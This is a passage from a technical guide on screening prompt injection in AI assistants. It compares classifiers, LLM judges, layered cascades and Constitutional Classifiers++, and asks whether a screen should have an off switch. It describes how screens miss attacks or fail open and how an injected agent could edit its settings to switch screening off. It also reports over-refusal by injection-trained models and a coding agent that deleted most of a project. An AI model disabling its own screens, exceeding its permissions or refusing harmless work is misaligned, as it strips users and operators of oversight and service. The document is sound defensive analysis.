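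This step cut the classifier's false alarms on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%, and attack detection rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Training the existing model further on the new sentences, instead of retraining from scratch, only brought false alarms down to 31.9%. The experiment also showed that a well-meant addition can introduce bias, since adding the 435 injections in unusual formats before this step had raised false alarms on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%.

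The 12.7% may be too favourable. Li and Liu didn't train on NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the corrective sentences and the test prompts, using the same instructions. The classifier also flagged about one in seven ordinary harmless prompts, which is too many for an email assistant that blocks whatever it flags.

The classifier is now called PIGuard, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented it under that name at a computational linguistics conference. *PIGuard* reports a 30.4% improvement on the best existing model. The 2024 version gave 30.8%, the relative increase in average accuracy from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 percentage points. That comparison was with open classifiers only, and Lakera's commercial product was about 6 points behind PIGuard. WashU, the university where the researchers developed the model, says PIGuard came first in a large Mozilla AI experiment with open-source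 guardrails.

### Harmless inputs that look like attacks

In January 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues returned to these biases in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They kept the input harmless and changed one surface feature at a time. They tested five separate classifiers on the 113 NotInject prompts that each contain three trigger words, then deleted the trigger words and tested again.

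| Classifier | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Prompts with three trigger words flagged | Same prompts flagged without the trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

According to the paper's summary, inserting a single trigger word increases false refusals by up to 50%. That figure seems to come from comparing the first two columns, but they contain different prompts, and each prompt in the second column has three trigger words. The last two columns, which are a fairer comparison, show a large effect for ProtectAI, about 10 points for Prompt Guard 2 and Lakera Guard, and almost none for Deepset's classifier, which flagged most of the prompts either way. So something about these short prompts besides the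 trigger words also set off the weaker classifiers.

The Lakera Guard result conflicts with the earlier one. Li and Liu's 2024 figure of 12.4% meant about 42 false alarms in all 339 prompts. Even if all 42 were among the 113 hardest prompts, the rate there would be 37%, well below 58.5%. The company may have changed the product, or the two teams may have set it up differently. Either way, a buyer shouldn't rely on an old measurement of a closed service.

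The study's most striking number, a refusal rate of 90%, comes from language models that developers had trained to resist injection, not from input classifiers. Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. With one form of this training, a Llama 3 model failed to answer 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones. However, their prompt for Llama put the second question in a slot that this training reserves for data, where the model is supposed to ignore instructions, so part of the result may be the defence working as intended. The published prompt for another model, Mistral, put both questions in the same slot, and the refusal rate for the second question still reached 89.6% with a different form of training, so the question's position seems to matter at least in that case.

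In a further test, accuracy on science and mathematics questions was lower after such training. The researchers attribute the drop to unfamiliar topics, but they didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the test can't show that unfamiliarity was the cause.

### When the user's task decides the answer

Better training examples can reduce a classifier's dependence on trigger words, but they can't supply information that the classifier never receives. Suppose an email says, "Forward this message to the whole team." If the user has asked the assistant to carry out the office manager's requests, and the office manager wrote the email, the assistant should forward it. If the user asked for a summary and the email came from a stranger, following the same instruction would send messages the user didn't want. A classifier that reads only the email's text must give it the same score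 in both cases.

The PIGuard classifier takes only the text of the prompt as input, according to Mozilla.ai's page *PIGuard*, and most of the other classifiers work the same way. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) generated training and test data that took the application's context into account. Their classifier produced far fewer false positives and false negatives on that data.

Rai (October 2026) trained a detector, nokast-secureRAG, to judge a retrieved passage together with the user's question. The detector is a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters. It writes a short explanation and then labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. A model with 35 billion parameters generated 5,233 labelled pairs. A second model, with 120 billion parameters, relabelled them without seeing the first labels and agreed on 95%. Rai trained the detector only on pairs where the two models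 agreed.

Rai compared it with five other systems, including a keyword filter and the same small model without the training. The table shows their results on a general test and on the 120 matched pairs of passages that share an ambiguous sentence.

| System | Attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged | Matched pairs with both passages right |
|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
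| ProtectAI v2 | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Keyword filter | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Untrained small model | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |

Random guessing would get both passages right in 25% of the pairs, so Llama Guard did about as well as chance. Prompt Guard 1 caught most of the attacks, but it did worse overall because it usually flagged the harmless passage as well.

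It is less clear that the user's question made the difference. When Rai blanked out the question in the general test, the detector still caught 98.7% of attacks, and its false positive rate rose only from 2.6% to 3.8%. Pairing each passage with an unrelated question raised the false positive rate to 8.5%. The question therefore helped prevent some false alarms, but the detector could usually identify an attack from the passage alone. Rai didn't report a test of the 120 pairs with the question removed. Since the surrounding passage also differed within each pair, a detector could classify both members correctly without seeing the question, as ProtectAI's did for more than half of the pairs.

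The labels of the matched pairs are also open to dispute. In roughly half of the pairs, the larger model's label for at least one passage differed from the intended one. Rai kept the intended labels on the grounds that they were correct by construction. But the larger model is more than 200 times the size of the detector, and so many differences suggest that some of the cases may be ambiguous.

The training and test data came from the same generator, and no attacker adapted to the detector. Rai also tried the detector on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a test in which attackers plant false facts instead of instructions, and it flagged only two. Rai treats this as a limit of the design. A screen for injections can't be expected to recognise false statements, so an operator worried about planted facts needs a different check.

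### A language model as the judge

A judge receives standing instructions that explain what counts as an injection, followed by the text to check. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025), for example, uses a second language model to give the input a score between 0 and 1, and by default rejects it if the score is above 0.8. Li and colleagues instead told the model to play the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, "with a strong security mindset", and to answer yes or no on whether each prompt was an injection.

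A judge is easy to change, because the builder can rewrite its instructions instead of collecting thousands of examples. But its results depend on the wording. Fomin tried four versions of the instructions with one Llama model, and its accuracy varied. A builder who edits a judge's instructions should therefore test it again, just as they would after retraining a classifier. A judge also costs much more per text than a classifier, and it can be slow. GPT-4o took about eight seconds per prompt in Li and Liu's comparison.

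The judge should have no tools. It reads text that may be hostile and only needs to return a verdict, so permission to send email or open files would add risk without improving the verdict. This follows the same reasoning as David C's advice on limiting a model's privileges.

Builders also have reasons to give the judge little context. If another company runs the judge, that company receives everything the judge reads, including any private files or earlier conversation. Extra text can also change the verdict for no good reason. Rai cites work by She and colleagues in which adding harmless retrieved documents changed Llama Guard's safety judgments in roughly 8% to 11% of cases.

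Without context, though, the judge can't tell whether a request fits the user's task. In one dataset that Fomin used, an agent looks up a product, and the result contains a polite request to email the user's search history to someone. The request looks suspicious mainly because the user asked about a laptop. Fomin also notes that Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard accept only text, not the descriptions of available tools that a detector needs to recognise attacks on agents.

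A reasonable compromise is to give the judge the user's current request, the source of the text and a list of what the agent can do, but no private files and no way to use the tools. These inputs would show that the user wanted a summary and that a stranger wrote the email. They would still leave out some relevant context, such as standing arrangements the user made weeks ago.

### CourtGuard's defence, prosecution and judge

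A single judge that decides too quickly might do better if it first read arguments for both verdicts. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tested this with three roles. One model argues that the text is harmless, another argues that it is an injection, and a third reads the text and both arguments, then gives a verdict. The paper compared this setup with a single judge, using three models small enough to run on a local computer. The attacks were 5,000 emails from a public injection contest, and the harmless texts were 330 prompts from NotInject.

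| Model | Attacks detected, single judge | Attacks detected, CourtGuard | NotInject flagged, single judge | NotInject flagged, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

CourtGuard had fewer false positives with two of the models and the same number with the third, but it was generally worse at detecting attacks. With Llama, its false positive rate was four points lower, but it missed about 85% of the attacks. On another test set of harmless prompts and jailbreaks, it again had fewer false positives and detected fewer attacks with all three models, although the paper's tables give conflicting figures for some of the detection rates.

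Wu and Maslowski suggest that the single judge often assumed an answer before giving its reasons, while the three-role design had to consider an innocent explanation. That may be right, but raising the threshold for flagging an input would also reduce both false alarms and detections. Both systems gave a final verdict instead of a score, so the researchers couldn't compare their detection rates at the same false positive rate. The results show that considering both sides made the system flag fewer inputs, but not that it made the verdicts better.

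The choice of model mattered more than the number of roles. With identical instructions, a single judge detected 95.7% of the email attacks when it ran on Gemma and 17.4% when it ran on Phi. Wu and Maslowski had refined those instructions on Gemma using 19 examples, which may have put the other two models at a disadvantage.

### Protecting the judge's verdict

A judge is itself a language model, so the text it is checking can mislead it.

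One option is to use a different model for the judge than for the assistant. Wording that works on one model may fail on another, so an attacker may have to fool both. The benefit is uncertain, because models trained on similar text can share weaknesses. Wu and Maslowski chose models they considered strong enough to resist injection, but they tested only fixed attacks from public datasets, none of them adapted to the judge.

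A narrow output format limits what a deceived judge can pass on. The software accepts only a number or one of two words, and treats any other answer as a broken check. The judge can still return a wrong verdict, but it can't send the attacker's instructions to the next model. CourtGuard has less of this protection between its own stages, because its two advocates write free text that may repeat the attacker's wording, and the judge reads that text alongside the original.

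The last reply is to keep other checks independent of the judge. If the judge classifies a text as harmless, that shouldn't cancel a rule match or a high classifier score, or give the assistant new permissions. Fomin's activation-based classifiers are one possible additional check. At the same false positive rate, they detected more of the indirect attacks and attacks on agents than Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard or a Llama judge. Unlike a permission check on the agent's actions, they need access to a language model's internal activations, which customers of a closed model don't have.

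## Combining the layers

A builder who has rules, a classifier and a judge has to decide what to do when their results differ. One option is to block a text if any layer flags it. Another is a cascade, which runs a layer that needs little computing on every text and passes only the uncertain cases to a layer that needs more. The first option catches more attacks, but a cascade usually blocks fewer harmless texts and needs much less computing overall.

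### Blocking if any layer objects

Suppose the rules detect 30% of attacks, the classifier 80% and the judge 90%, with false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 2%. (These figures are invented.) An attack reaches the model only if all three layers miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is the product of the three miss rates:

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014

Of 1,000 attacks, the rules catch 300, the classifier catches 560 of the remaining 700, and the judge catches 126 of the last 140. The three layers together miss 14 attacks, or 1.4%, while the judge alone would miss 100.

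A harmless input must also pass all three layers. The chance of that is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 96.9%, so the screen blocks about 3.1% of harmless inputs.

Both results change if the layers tend to make the same mistakes:

| Overlap between the layers' errors | Attacks that pass | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 10% | 2% |
| Independent errors | 1.4% | 3.1% |
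| None | 0% | 3.1% |

In the worst case, the rules and the classifier miss every attack that the judge misses, so they add no detection. The false positive rate changes much less, because false alarms are rare enough that they seldom coincide. The builder can therefore predict the extra false alarms fairly well, but not the extra protection.

Extra strictness can also block more legitimate actions. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested a layered check on an agent's proposed actions rather than its incoming text. The default setting blocked 277 of 280 attack cases and none of the 50 legitimate actions. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the legitimate actions. Fokou refined the rules during testing, so both settings may do worse on new cases.

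The order of the layers affects how much work the screen does, but not which texts it blocks. Running the fastest layer first lets the software stop as soon as a layer flags the text. But a harmless text has to go through every layer, and nearly all ordinary email is harmless, so the judge still runs on almost every text. Wu and Maslowski point out that a judge on local hardware can take several seconds per text, and this would delay every ordinary message the email assistant handles.

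Running the layers at the same time reduces the delay to that of the slowest one. The software can also start the assistant's model before the screen has finished. The *model armor* documentation page for LiteLLM, which forwards requests to language models, lists a mode that does this. It suits a chatbot that can hold back its answer until the screen finishes. An agent would also have to hold back every tool call, or it might act on an injection before the screen finds it.

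### Why layers miss the same attacks

Independence means that an attack that gets past the classifier is no more likely than any other attack to get past the judge. That is rarely true, mainly because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of the attacks are crude and half are careful, and the three layers have the same overall detection rates as before:

| Layer | Crude attacks detected | Careful attacks detected | All attacks detected |
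|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 58% | 2% | 30% |
| Classifier | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| Judge | 99% | 81% | 90% |

Even if the errors are independent within each group, about 7.1% of careful attacks get past all three layers, and almost no crude ones do. Overall, 3.5% of attacks pass, two and a half times the 1.4% from the simple calculation. An attacker could raise that rate to 7.1% by sending only careful attacks.

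Layers can also have a common origin. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of fifteen detectors, lists products from ProtectAI, Meta and others that all started from the same small model, DeBERTa-v3. Developers also often train on the same public datasets. If a builder uses the same language model to label the classifier's training data and to act as the judge, the classifier will learn some of the judge's mistakes.

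Other gaps affect every layer, whatever method it uses. No layer receives the plain text of a passage that the software fails to decode, or any text from a field that the software never passes to the screen. Layers can also share too narrow a definition of an attack. For example, a rule and a trained classifier that both look for overrides would miss the supplier's polite request for the customer list.

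Builders can measure how much their layers overlap by running every layer on the same set of attacks, including those another layer has already flagged, and counting how many get past all of them. Ordinary logs won't show the overlap if the software stops at the first flag, because the later layers never run on those texts.

The best way to reduce the overlap is to give the layers different information. A second classifier that reads the same text adds less than a judge that also receives the user's request.

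### Passing uncertain cases to a costlier layer

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little compute ruled out most negative examples and left the ambiguous ones to layers that needed more.

Suppose a classifier takes 10 milliseconds and sends 5% of inputs to a judge that takes 2 seconds. The average delay is:

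10 + (0.05 × 2,000) = 110 milliseconds

Most inputs wait 10 milliseconds and one in twenty waits slightly over 2 seconds, so none waits the average of 110 milliseconds. *Gate AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a screen with a deferred second stage. The screen's median delay was 53 milliseconds and its mean was 104, but the slowest 5% of requests took at least 571 milliseconds.

Agents use the slow path more often than chatbots because they read more texts per task. If an agent collects 20 tool results and each has a 5% chance of going to the judge, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

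If the classifier uses 1 unit of compute per text and the judge uses 100, running both on everything uses 101 units per text, while the cascade uses an average of 6.

In exchange, the cascade can detect fewer attacks than the judge would alone, and never more. The software blocks an attack only if the classifier sends it on and the judge then flags it. Suppose the classifier sends on 95% of attacks, and the judge would detect 90% of all attacks if it read them. The cascade detects 85.5% if their errors are independent. Otherwise, it detects between 85% and 90%, depending on how many attacks both would miss.

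For the same reason, the cascade has fewer false positives. If the judge flags 2% of harmless texts, the cascade blocks only 0.1% of harmless texts when the two layers' errors are independent. It could still block up to 2% if both layers flag the same ones. So the main risk from overlap in a cascade is shared false alarms, whereas it is shared misses when any layer can block.

The threshold for sending texts to the judge should be much lower than a threshold for blocking them. A false alarm at this stage takes two seconds of computing, while a missed attack goes straight to the model. Even with a low threshold, attacks that the classifier scores as clearly harmless never reach the judge. Sending the judge a random sample of low-scoring texts would at least help the builder estimate how common such misses are.

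A builder can mix the two arrangements. Narrow rules and very high classifier scores block a text immediately, very low scores let it through, and everything else goes to the judge. Some other rules only send texts to the judge.

The security team's bulletin about invoices shows why that distinction is useful. If the rule that matches "disregard" near "instructions" can block by itself, no later layer can let the bulletin through. If the rule only sends matching texts to the judge, the judge can recognise that the bulletin is a warning and let it through. But an attacker's convincing imitation of a warning may also get through, so this treatment suits broad rules with many false alarms. The judge shouldn't be able to cancel a match from a narrow rule that is almost always right.

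Most cascades use the same routing rule for every input. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) observes that existing designs set this rule before seeing the text, and proposes reasoning about each input first to choose a detector. A long contract and a short chat message could then go to different detectors. This approach also adds a component that reads hostile text, and an attack that misleads that component could be sent to the detector least likely to catch it.

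### A three-layer defence with layers removed

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, from June 2026, tested every combination of three layers for a customer-support chatbot that looks up documents. Besides screening input, the defence changes how the software assembles the prompt and checks the model's answers.

The input layer checks the user's message in two steps. It first compares the message against a set of patterns, and a match can let the message through with a flag, remove the matching part, or block the message. A small classifier then scores the message, with one threshold for blocking and another for flagging. A flagged message continues with a note to the output layer, and that note can cause the system to send the model's answer to a person for review.

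The context layer labels each piece of text as coming from the operator, the document collection or the user. It tells the model to refuse instructions from a less trusted source that conflict with those from a more trusted one. It also checks each retrieved document against a simpler set of patterns and removes or marks any that match.

The output layer compares the answer with the hidden system prompt to detect leaks, looks for phrases that suggest the model has accepted an attacker's instructions, and scores the answer for harmful content. It also measures how far the answer departs from the chatbot's normal manner.

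The researchers tested the combinations on 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and averaged the results across the models. The third column below gives the expected attack success rate if each added layer stopped the same proportion of attacks as it did alone. For example, the input layer alone cut successful attacks to 62% of their original number, so the calculation multiplies by 0.62 wherever that layer is present.

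| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Expected if independent | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 0% |
| Input | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| Context | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Input and context | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

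All three layers together did better than any pair, and better than the independence calculation predicts. The input and context layers as a pair did almost exactly as well as predicted. The input and output layers did slightly worse, possibly because they share some weaknesses of their common encoder, the small model that turns text into numbers for comparison. The three layers together may have beaten the prediction because they work at different points. The input layer never reads retrieved documents, while the context and output layers can stop attacks that arrive that way. But that should also have helped the input and context pair beat the prediction.

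The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual contributions. Its own figures contradict this. Alone, the layers reduced the attack success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which add up to 79.6, while the full system reduced it by 60.1. No system could have reduced it by more than 79.6 points, because the rate was only 71.4% to begin with.

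The false positive rate is also hard to explain. It is 4.8% for the full system and 5.1% for the input layer alone, even though later layers can't unblock queries that the input layer has blocked. The researchers suggest that the context layer leaves fewer injections for the output layer to handle. This doesn't explain the lower rate, because they measured false positives on harmless queries, which contain no injections.

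The paper describes sources for 2,240 attacks, but its table lists 2,840 across the training, validation and test sets. Many of the attacks are paraphrases of each other, and the paper describes no step to keep versions of the same attack from appearing in both the training and test sets. The classifier may therefore have been trained on paraphrases of the test attacks, which would make the input layer look more effective than it is.

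In 32 test cases, the attack got past all three layers. The researchers attribute 12 of these to new wording that the input layer didn't recognise and 8 to retrieved documents that hinted at an instruction without stating it. Another 7 changed the chatbot's manner too little to trigger the output check. They attribute the last 5 to attacks spread over several turns, although they also say they tested each attack as a single message.

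The median delay was 61.2 milliseconds, with 20.5 from the input layer, 11.5 from the context layer and 29.2 from the output layer. The researchers measured this with one request at a time on dedicated hardware, and they expect longer delays when many users compete for the shared encoder.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, specifically attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers found ways to make each half look harmless by itself, so the newer system judges the prompt and the answer together. It works in three steps:

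1. A probe scores the exchange while the model writes its answer. The probe is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, so it adds almost no computing.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The software combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier, and uses the result to decide whether to refuse.

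The weighted score combines the probe's and classifier's scores instead of letting the classifier override the probe. Two moderately high scores can lead to a refusal, and one very high score can outweigh a doubtful one.

The researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe sent on would have ended in a refusal.

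The paper compares this design with three others that the researchers built or rebuilt. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.

| Design | Computing cost | Traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
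| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computation from the single exchange classifier, which used 50% more computation than the older system, to the final design. The reduction relative to the older system is about 29-fold.

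Only part of the saving came from using two stages. The version with a small classifier followed by a larger one used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but updating the larger classifier and the software around it alone gave a threefold reduction. Adding the small classifier therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8. Replacing the small classifier with the probe made a bigger difference, reducing compute a further eightfold.

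The apparent drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. The paper compares the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its 2025 system. In the researchers' own comparison, however, the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The last step greatly reduced the computation the system needed, but it did not reduce refusals. None of these percentages is a false positive rate, because some of the refused requests may have been real attempts to get forbidden help.

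Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts against the final design. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the design is more robust than the two-classifier cascade, because at the cascade's rate they would have found one or two.

The study also gives some evidence on shared errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak testing, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though the researchers had trained all of them on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to measure its performance, which favours the combinations somewhat. However, equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

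Detectors that use different information can make errors that are less correlated, though still not fully independent. The evidence comes from jailbreaks on one subject, so builders would need a separate test to know whether this holds for prompt injection.

### When a layer fails

A layer that times out, runs out of budget or fails to load gives no verdict, and the software should never treat a missing verdict as a low score. Suppose a screen averages the scores from a classifier and a judge, and blocks at 0.5. If the classifier gives a text 0.9 and the software records the judge's missing score as 0, the average is 0.45 and the text goes through.

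The same detector can fail open in one product and closed in another. Model Armor is a Google service that screens prompts and answers. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform continues without screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. But a request fails if it names a screening template that doesn't exist in the region. LiteLLM, which can also send text to Model Armor, rejects the request by default if the service returns an error.

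A developer using Google's integration can't tell from a normal answer whether the screening ran. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* recommends turning on logging and counting skipped or failed checks separately from clean results. Otherwise, a screening outage would look like a period without attacks.

How serious a failure is depends on which layer fails and how the layers are combined. In the example where any layer can block, if the errors are independent, losing the rules raises the share of attacks that pass from 1.4% to 2%, while losing the judge raises it to 14%. A builder might reasonably keep the email assistant running briefly without the rules, but not without the judge.

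In a cascade, only the texts that the classifier flags as suspicious go to the judge. If the judge is down, letting those texts through would admit most of the attacks that the cascade normally catches. Holding them affects only about 5% of harmless traffic, so failing closed is much less disruptive than in a system where every text has to wait for the judge.

If the classifier stops working and the software sends everything to the judge instead, the judge's workload becomes 20 times as large, and the judge may fail too. The software needs to limit how much it sends and queue the rest.

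Fokou treats the three kinds of failure differently. If a layer returns an error, the system blocks the action. If the judge has used up its daily budget, the system continues with its rules and classifier. If the user hasn't installed the classifier, the system runs on rules and shows a warning at the start of the session. Only the first response strictly fails closed, because the other two let the agent continue with less protection.

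For the email assistant, a sensible policy would treat them differently too.

A timeout usually affects one message and may be over in seconds. The software can retry once and, if that fails, hold the message while the assistant works on the others. If the user urgently needs a summary, the software can switch off the assistant's ability to send email and open other files before letting it summarize the message, so that a missed injection can do less damage. An injection could still distort the summary, so it should carry a warning that the screen didn't finish checking the message.

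The judge's budget may run out for the rest of the day, possibly because an attacker sent many borderline messages. Separate limits for each sender make such an attack harder, and an alert at, say, 80% of the budget gives the operator time to respond. Once the budget runs out, the software should hold the messages that need the judge or send them to a person. It shouldn't raise the classifier's threshold to shorten the queue, because that would let the suspicious messages through.

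If a layer fails to load, every message skips that layer's check until somebody notices. The software should therefore test at startup that each required layer returns the expected verdict on a known text, and disable the features that depend on a layer that fails this test. A warning on the screen isn't enough for an assistant that runs unattended. Mandatory checks can cause outages, so the operator needs to decide in advance which features can run without which layers.

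## Deciding whether the screen needs an off switch

An assistant can lose its screen because of an outage or because someone uses an off switch, for example to read an email that the screen has wrongly blocked. If the builder leaves the switch out, the screen becomes a non-disableable safeguard, meaning that no setting available to the operator or the user can turn it off.

Some settings work as off switches. A user can remove the protection completely by raising the threshold above the highest possible score, exempting every sender, or setting the screen to log attacks without blocking them. A builder who wants a screen that cannot be switched off has to restrict these settings too.

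### Who may change a protection

Computer security has an older version of this question. Under discretionary access control, a file's owner decides who may read or change it, while under mandatory access control, a central authority sets rules that the owner can't change. *Mandatory access control (MAC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the military example of a top-secret document whose owner can neither decide who has top-secret clearance nor downgrade the document to secret.

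An off switch in the user's settings is a discretionary control. Under the definition in NIST's *discretionary access control (DAC)*, a "subject" with access, which can be a person or a program, may be able to pass that access on or change the rules. An agent that runs with the user's permissions may therefore be able to use the switch.

A screen can be mandatory for a company's employees but discretionary for its administrators, who can switch it off. NIST also allows for "trusted subjects", which an organisation exempts from some of its mandatory rules. So the builder has to decide whether to have a switch and which people and programs can use it.

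Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper on computers with many users, listed eight principles for designing protection. Three of them bear directly on the switch:

- The system should refuse access unless it has a reason to allow it, so that the default is safe.
- The system should check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
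- The protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

An off switch, or a maintenance mode that skips the screen, conflicts with the principle of checking every access. But Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but isn't necessarily wrong. An input screen also can't give definite answers, unlike the checks they had in mind, such as whether someone has permission to open a file.

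### Settings that the agent can change

If the screen has an off switch, any person or program that can change that setting can remove the protection. Suppose a coding agent can edit the project file that contains its screen's settings. If the screen misses one injection, and the model follows it and edits the file to turn screening off, the software won't screen anything that arrives afterwards.

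If the agent can switch off the screen, each missed attack is more serious, because one successful injection could get the agent to do so and leave later attacks unscreened. If the screen detects 90% of attacks and its misses are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The screen would still catch about 90% of later attacks if the agent couldn't turn it off.

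Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) is the advisory on CVE-2025-53773, a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a developer's computer through a coding assistant. Microsoft released a fix and knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. The advisory doesn't mention settings, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists the flaw among cases where an agent could change its editor's security settings.

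Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a mechanism users can deliberately bypass may prevent accidents but has little value against a systematic attack. This applies fully to direct injection, where the user is the attacker and would switch the screen off first. In indirect injection, the user's switch helps the attacker only if hostile text can get the agent or the user to turn the screen off.

A builder could accept all of this and still keep the switch, as long as the agent can't reach it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking every change an agent tries to make to its configuration files, without letting the user approve exceptions. The user can still edit the files by hand.

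Some coding tools have weaker protection. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, an agent can by default edit most project files freely but needs the user's approval to change configuration files. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a similar approval step, but according to its security guide, the step isn't guaranteed to prevent changes made through commands or other tools, and modes that approve actions automatically can skip it. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to its commands.

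NVIDIA therefore recommends enforcing the restrictions in the operating system, where they cover every program the agent starts. Protecting the setting is mostly enough if the operating system enforces the restrictions this way or if the setting is on a server the agent cannot access. Removing the switch without such separation would achieve little, because an agent that can edit a settings file may also be able to edit or stop the screening program.

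Even with every restriction on the agent in place, an attacker whose email is quarantined could phone the user and ask them to turn the screen off.

### Protection that people never switch on

Optional protection often stays unused. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that spreads between OpenClaw agents and found that running the agents' tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment separate from the rest of the computer, stopped it. None of the 82 public configuration files they could read had the sandbox switched on.

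A sandbox limits an agent's actions and doesn't screen its input, so this is only indirect evidence about screens. The sample is also weak. The files came from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and most were templates or backups, with only 14 from active deployments. Even if those 14 were a random sample, finding no sandbox among them would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with almost a fifth of all deployments using one.

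NVIDIA reports a similar pattern from six months of security assessments. The agents that its testers exploited typically lacked basic controls, such as limits on who could use the agent or on its network connections. This finding covers only the exploited agents, so we can't use it to estimate how many agents have those controls.

None of this requires a screen that can't be switched off. OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default, so the AgentWorm finding supports having protection on by default. It can't show how many people would have turned off a sandbox that was already running.

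Saltzer and Schroeder argue for safe defaults because some mistakes are easier to discover than others. If a system needs a reason to allow access, its mistakes shut out users who should have been let in, and they soon complain, whereas if it needs a reason to refuse access, its mistakes let people in and may go unnoticed. An input screen needs a reason to refuse input, so nobody may notice when it misses something or when it is off. The software should therefore treat a missing, misspelt or unreadable setting as "on".

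A protective default covers people who would neglect to turn the protection on, but it doesn't help once someone has a reason to turn it off. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents. Three left the sandbox off until the user turned it on, two had it on by default, and one had no sandbox. The two with it on by default would offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it failed inside.

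### Switches that stay off

People disable checks that get in their way. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes blocked ordinary work such as running tests, and that repeated offers to leave the sandbox pushed users to disable it completely. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports. To avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session, some users had chosen a mode that approved every action.

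In one report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user may have forgotten to turn the protection back on, but could also have left it off deliberately.

These examples come from reports of problems, so they can't show how often people disable a protection without harm. Approval requests and sandboxes also interrupt people in ways that an accurate input screen wouldn't. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often people switch off an injection screen or how long they leave it off.

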